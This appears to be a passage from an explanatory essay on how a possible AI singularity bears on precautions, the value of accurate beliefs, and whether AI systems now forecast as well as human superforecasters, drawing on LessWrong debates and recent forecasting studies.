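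It is more useful to ask whether anyone knows if the precaution would raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. An effect as small as one in 100 billion may just as easily raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, think that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. If the direction of the effect is unknown, multiplying the effect by 10^20 gives no reason to act.

Counting only the possible catastrophe is incomplete, because delaying a singularity can also do enormous harm. About 60 million people die each year. If a singularity would end disease and ageing, a precaution that delayed it by a year might result in tens of millions more deaths.

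People who want to dismiss a singularity because it sounds like Pascal's argument would first have to show that its probability is tiny, since the objection applies only then. Priors based on other technologies put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 6 to 30 per cent, and even a small fraction of that would justify many ordinary precautions. The objection is more relevant to whether one person's donation could change the outcome, but a tiny probability needs justification there too. Alexander criticized the journalist Dylan Matthews for suggesting that the chance of affecting the risk from AI might be only 10^-67, since nobody could know that it was so low.

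### Planning for more than one future

Sarma and colleagues recommend looking first for actions that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by some unexpected route. Their examples include technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The threshold formula shows why these are attractive. If a precaution also brings a benefit B whether or not a singularity happens, it is worth buying when:

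p > (C − B)/L

Suppose a testing office costs $1 billion, would prevent a loss of $20 billion in a singularity, and does $800 million worth of useful work whether or not one occurs. The office is worth funding if the probability of a singularity is above 1 per cent, whereas without that ordinary work the probability would have to be above 5 per cent. If the ordinary work were worth $1 billion, even someone who was sure that no singularity was coming should support the office.

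Other policies make sense only under certain assumptions about timing. Adopting strict safety rules in the next few years assumes that powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or doing more than half of AI research. They don't think such evidence should trigger automatic responses, because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and it was hard to agree at the time on what each one meant.

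They also suggest waiting for different evidence in different areas. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests. Help for workers can wait for actual job losses, but only if the government has already set up unemployment insurance and retraining programs, which takes years.

This approach works less well if AGI is very close. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready if it arrived within one to four years. The approach also doesn't settle the most consequential choices. A long halt to AI development, for example, could prevent a catastrophe or delay cures for many diseases, and it has no large side benefit to lower its threshold. For a choice like that, a government has to consider how likely a singularity is.

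## Does a possible singularity make accurate beliefs more valuable or less?

An accurate belief has practical value if it leads someone to a better decision. Economists define the value of information as how much better a person can expect to do with it than without it. A possible singularity can raise or lower that value, depending on what the person can do about it.

### How much is an answer worth?

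Suppose an action pays 100 if a singularity comes and loses 20 if it doesn't, while doing nothing pays zero. If the chance of a singularity is 20 per cent, acting is worth:

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4

Acting without knowing whether a singularity is coming is worth 4 on average, which is more than zero, so the person should act. Someone who knew for certain would act only if it was coming, gaining 100 in 20 per cent of cases and losing nothing in the others, which is worth 20 on average. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth the difference, 16.

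Knowledge is worth most to people who are nearly undecided about whether to act. Acting in this example is worthwhile if the chance is above one in six, and someone who puts the chance at one in six would gain almost 17 from perfect knowledge. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent will do nothing, and perfect knowledge would improve on that in only one case in a hundred, so it is worth 1 to them. It is also worth only 1 to someone who puts the chance at 95 per cent, because it would save them 20 in one case out of 20.

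Nobody can predict the future perfectly. The table shows how much an adviser is worth to the person who starts at 20 per cent, assuming the adviser is equally reliable whether or not a singularity is coming.

| How often the adviser is right | Value of the advice |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 80% | 8.8 |
| 60% | 1.6 |
| 55% | 0 |

The last adviser knows something, but not enough to change what the person should do. If this adviser says that no singularity is coming, the person should lower their probability from 20 to 17.0 per cent, which is still just above the one in six needed to justify acting. Even perfect knowledge has no value to someone whose best choice is the same whether or not a singularity is coming.

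### High stakes and late feedback

The simplest reason to think that a possible singularity makes accurate beliefs more valuable is that the gains and losses could be enormous. If both payoffs in the example were a million times larger, knowledge would be worth a million times as much.

Another reason is that people may not be able to wait for a singularity to begin before acting. If the action were still worth 100 at that point, waiting would be worth 20, and nobody would need a forecast. But if acting late is worth only 10, waiting is worth 2, less than the 4 from acting now. Knowing the answer in advance is then worth the full 16.

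Salamon (2010), in *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn’t) help*, argued that people need to reason carefully when feedback comes late. Someone learning to sculpt, cook or sell hardly needs to, because they can copy good examples, try many methods and keep what works. People can't use this approach to find out which investments will be safe for the next forty years, or what will happen to humanity in the long run. According to Salamon, people usually respond to such questions by calling them unscientific or by measuring something similar but easier, as when they judge charities by their overheads instead of their results. Neither response helps someone who has to make a choice that depends on the answer.

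Salamon had been talking to a man she called Jim, who wanted a career that would help a singularity go well. He planned to promote free markets, hoping this would make poor countries richer, so that more people would get an education and some of them would work on humanity's future. A commenter counted eight steps in the plan. If each had an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would have a 17 per cent chance. Jim might never have found out if the plan failed, so he needed to notice the problem beforehand.

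Custom is often a good substitute for reasoning because it preserves what earlier people learned by trial and error. Another commenter suggested that people could ask their parents or grandparents about retirement investments. Salamon answered that many Americans had trusted property, which had been safe for generations but then stopped being safe. No earlier generation has experienced a singularity, so there is no custom based on experience to follow.

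Luke Muehlhauser, who later studied the record of long-range forecasts, wrote in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* (2011) that his understanding of rationality was the main reason he took the problems of machine superintelligence seriously. He complained that sceptics rely on useful but vague rules such as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", whereas probability theory makes them exact, for example by showing how strong the evidence for an unlikely claim must be.

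But probability theory is only a method for combining starting probabilities with evidence. It doesn't supply either. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were used to reasoning with probabilities, and most of them thought AI was much less dangerous than the AI experts did. Muehlhauser's conclusion therefore depends on his starting probabilities and evidence as well as the method he recommends.

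### Can people use the knowledge?

If nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, knowing that one is coming may be worthless. Suppose the action in the example were instead equally likely to gain or lose 100 in a singularity, and nobody could tell which. Acting would then be worth nothing on average if a singularity came and would lose 20 if it didn't, so the person should not act, whatever the forecast. Bostrom made a similar point about steering the future. But this applies only to choices that depend on what the world will be like afterwards. Someone deciding whether to start a twenty-year project only needs to know whether the present world will last that long.

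Most people also can't affect whether a singularity happens or how it turns out. For them, accuracy matters only in private decisions such as saving, where it may be worth less than it seems. The saver who would give up as much as $250,000 of spending should keep saving if the chance of no singularity is above a third. At a 20 per cent chance of a singularity, perfect knowledge would be worth up to $50,000 to this person. But an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because even if the adviser predicted a singularity, its probability would rise only to 50 per cent and the person should still save.

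A government or an AI company, by contrast, makes large decisions that depend on the answer. The value of an accurate forecast therefore varies much more between people than it would for next year's inflation, which affects nearly everyone a little.

### Does better reasoning help in practice?

Even people with important decisions to make may gain little from studying how to reason. In *Extreme Rationality* (2009), Alexander looked for practical benefits from the techniques taught on sites like LessWrong, beyond those of an educated person's ordinary good sense. He counted money, status, popularity and scientific discovery, but not truth or the satisfaction of understanding. When someone asked readers how the techniques had improved their lives, only a handful replied, and most of the benefits they described weren't very practical. Alexander guessed that the correlation between these skills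 and success was about 0.1. If both follow a bell curve, someone better at reasoning than 98 per cent of people would, on average, be more successful than about 58 per cent.

Alexander thought that willpower was usually the scarcer resource. If the person in the first example follows their knowledge only half the time, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, the value of that knowledge falls from 16 to 8. He also argued that people already think well about practical matters. For example, a good pool player doesn't calculate the paths of the balls, and studying calculus wouldn't help them much.

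The first commenter replied that people make many predictable mistakes in ordinary life, such as spending years training for a job without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. In *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction*, Friedman (2010) was harsher than Alexander, arguing that LessWrong made people less effective. This criticism had persuaded Jim to block the site.

Alexander's evidence was a discussion thread, his own experience and a few historical examples, so 0.1 is only a guess. His explanation also supports Salamon's case. He wrote that people who are "cold and calculating" about business can be wildly irrational about politics, religion and philosophy. Beliefs about a singularity are more like the second group, because people rarely suffer for getting them wrong. Better reasoning might greatly improve those beliefs without making anyone richer, and Alexander's measure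 of success wouldn't reflect the improvement.

### Could AI do the forecasting?

If AI can forecast better than people, people may not need to be good forecasters themselves. The main test of whether it can is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems give probabilities for future events, so, as Epoch AI notes, they can't have seen the answers in training. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a computer generates the other half from data such as share prices.

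In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that superforecasters were more accurate than the best model, with an average Brier penalty of 0.081 against 0.101. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. They did so slightly sooner. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one between them would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time.

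Superforecasters had expected AI to take longer to beat their score, and many thought it would mean little when it did. Their median forecast in early 2026 was that this would happen by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. Several superforecasters warned that many questions suited machines with quick access to data, and that with so many systems entering, one would eventually win by luck.

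In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the July result. It pointed out that the superforecasters had answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and mostly alone, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, added that the newer AI systems had answered entirely different questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch expects AI to do very well where data is plentiful and conditions are stable, but sees no proof yet that it can do so on subjects such as geopolitics and emerging technology. The institute had itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

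Contests in which people and AI answer the same questions also show a very small gap between them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. A year earlier they had won by about 20. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Metaculus professionals are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, but these results make it hard to attribute the ForecastBench result entirely to the old human scores.

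de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is a forecaster's account of changing his mind. In 2025 he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He had also begun working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

### What AI forecasters have yet to show

On ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, entrants can see a recent market price, which someone forecasting a singularity lacks. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9, on a scale where always answering "50 per cent" scores 50. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but 442 of the 527 entries Dominus tested did significantly worse than the market. The institute's own test models typically scored 68.1 with the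 price and 51.5 without it.

These test models are much simpler than Cassi's system, so the best AI may rely less on market prices. Still, no market offers a reliable price for a singularity in 2070, because few people will tie up their money for decades.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions. It lists four kinds of forecast for which this is still unproven:

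- conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to growth if AI can do most jobs
- causal forecasts, such as whether a particular law would make a disaster less likely
- forecasts of AI progress
- long-range forecasts

Someone deciding what to do about a singularity needs all four. In an earlier test, the institute found AI much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. To test causal forecasts, it uses the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with history.

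AI forecasters, like human forecasters, also tend to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year, but it did. According to researchers at the institute, telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the model just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out the consequences.

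AI forecasters could still change what accuracy is worth to an individual. If a free AI forecaster were right about the singularity 80 per cent of the time, the person in the first example could expect 12.8 by following it. Perfect knowledge would then add only 7.2, instead of 16, so they would have less reason to investigate further. If the forecaster were right 55 per cent of the time, it would add nothing, and perfect knowledge from elsewhere would still be worth 16. People therefore need to judge how reliable an AI forecaster is on this question, which they can't do from its record on elections and share prices.

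### Do good forecasters agree about the long run?

The organizers of the 2022 tournament had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose views on long-range risks, such as those from AI, to trust. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

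This is good evidence against a strong link, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed. With 169 participants, researchers can confidently distinguish a correlation from zero only if it is above about 0.15. Luck in the accuracy scores also makes real correlations look smaller. If luck accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.11.

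*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) finds that even 100 questions are too few to separate skill from luck reliably. Suppose each event has a 50 per cent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says "50 per cent" every time and gets a total Brier penalty of exactly 25. A poor forecaster who says "30 per cent" or "70 per cent" at random gets about 29 on average, but roughly 2 per cent of these poor forecasters will beat the perfect one, rising to about 13 per cent if there are only 38 questions.

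The result also doesn't show that short-range accuracy is useless for long-range forecasting. The institute compared people's short-range accuracy with their long-range beliefs, and nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are right. The best short-range forecasters might also be more accurate over a century. But they disagree with each other about as much as everyone else does, so people can't settle the argument by siding with them.

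*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about digital minds (computers with experiences of their own), had a similar result. It measured how well the experts could predict each other's answers. The better predictors tended to expect digital minds to multiply faster once they existed, but no correlation was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Predicting colleagues' answers is also a different skill from predicting events, so this is weaker evidence than the tournament's.

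### Can people train for this?

People can probably learn to forecast AI progress better over a year or two, because they can check the results. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, both AI researchers and superforecasters expected much too little progress. By the second year, the AI researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Feedback seems to have helped the people who knew the subject, although they might have learned only to raise their forecasts, which would then be too high if progress slowed.

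Standard forecasting training might even make forecasts about AI worse. Good forecasters learn to start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. Some experts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suspect that this works worse for AI than reasoning from a few general principles, such as the steady gains from training larger models. Others attribute the poor results of using base rates to a single run of bad luck, since one surprise about AI affects every question about it. If this second group is right, forecasters who abandon base rates will do worse in the long run.

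Discussion alone doesn't seem to be enough. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters did not change each other's views much during four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament. Salamon thought that a fairly small amount of reading and practice could make many people much better at reasoning, but this was a personal impression. The claim would be hard to test for long-range questions, because the teachers and most of their students might die before the outcomes were known.

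### The danger of taking strange arguments seriously

A person who learns to follow arguments wherever they lead may end up with worse beliefs than someone who ignores them. One of Salamon's readers worried about people who neglect their pensions because they expect a superhuman machine either to kill them or to make them immortal. The reader thought nearly everyone would do better to rely on data and expert judgement. Another agreed that most people would fare badly if they acted on their abstract reasoning, and predicted "explotions, martyrs and deaths by stoning".

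A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose someone meets 100 strange arguments, of which five are right. They accept four of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, leaving them with four true beliefs and 19 false ones. If acting on a true belief gains 100 and acting on a false one loses 20, they gain 20 in total, barely more than if they had ignored all 100 arguments. They would lose 170 if they accepted 30 per cent of the wrong arguments, and gain 305 if they accepted only 5 per cent.

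Someone who is bad at spotting wrong arguments should therefore ignore strange ones, or at least not act on them. Weak willpower may even protect such people, since they won't do much about what they believe. As a warning, Alexander cited the philosopher Alfred Korzybski, who taught techniques for clearing confusion from the mind. The only follower Alexander knew of who built an empire on them was L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology.

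Salamon replied that the point of studying reasoning was to get better at judging each argument separately, applying the same standards to welcome and unwelcome claims, not to accept everything on a particular website. In the example, that means accepting a smaller share of the wrong arguments, which is worth far more than finding the last true argument. It would raise the gain from 20 to at most 120.

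The advice to rely on experts works well for most questions, but experts disagree widely about a singularity and have no track records on it to compare. Someone who defers to them still has to choose which ones. The safest approach for most people is to take a strange argument seriously when deciding what to believe, but to demand much more evidence before making large sacrifices or doing anything irreversible because of it.

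### Accuracy for its own sake

Muehlhauser distinguished epistemic rationality, which aims at true beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which aims at achieving one's goals. He gave priority to instrumental rationality because the point of having true beliefs is usually to achieve something. He knew people who would have achieved more by spending less time on rationality and more on their social skills.

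But some people want accurate beliefs for their own sake. Alexander had gained "countless clarity-of-mind benefits" from the techniques whose practical value he doubted, and he objected to readers who thought he needed a better reason for being there. The value of information doesn't include curiosity. In the first example, an answer that changes no decision is worth nothing, but a curious person might spend years looking for it, as astronomers do with the origin of the universe. If an AI forecaster gave only a number, that might be enough for a pension fund, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who was curious.

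The calculation also leaves out distress. A person who becomes convinced of a 30 per cent chance of disaster, and can do nothing about it, may just be unhappier. Information can never hurt anyone in the calculation, because people can always ignore useless information when making a decision.

Alexander suggested that anyone who studies reasoning for practical reasons keep a tally of their conscious decisions and mark each one that had at least a one-in-three chance of coming out differently because of special reasoning techniques. When he tried this for a few days, he marked almost none. Someone who follows singularity forecasts could keep the same tally for decisions the forecasts might have changed. A minister responsible for AI policy might mark several decisions a month, while most people would probably go years between marks.
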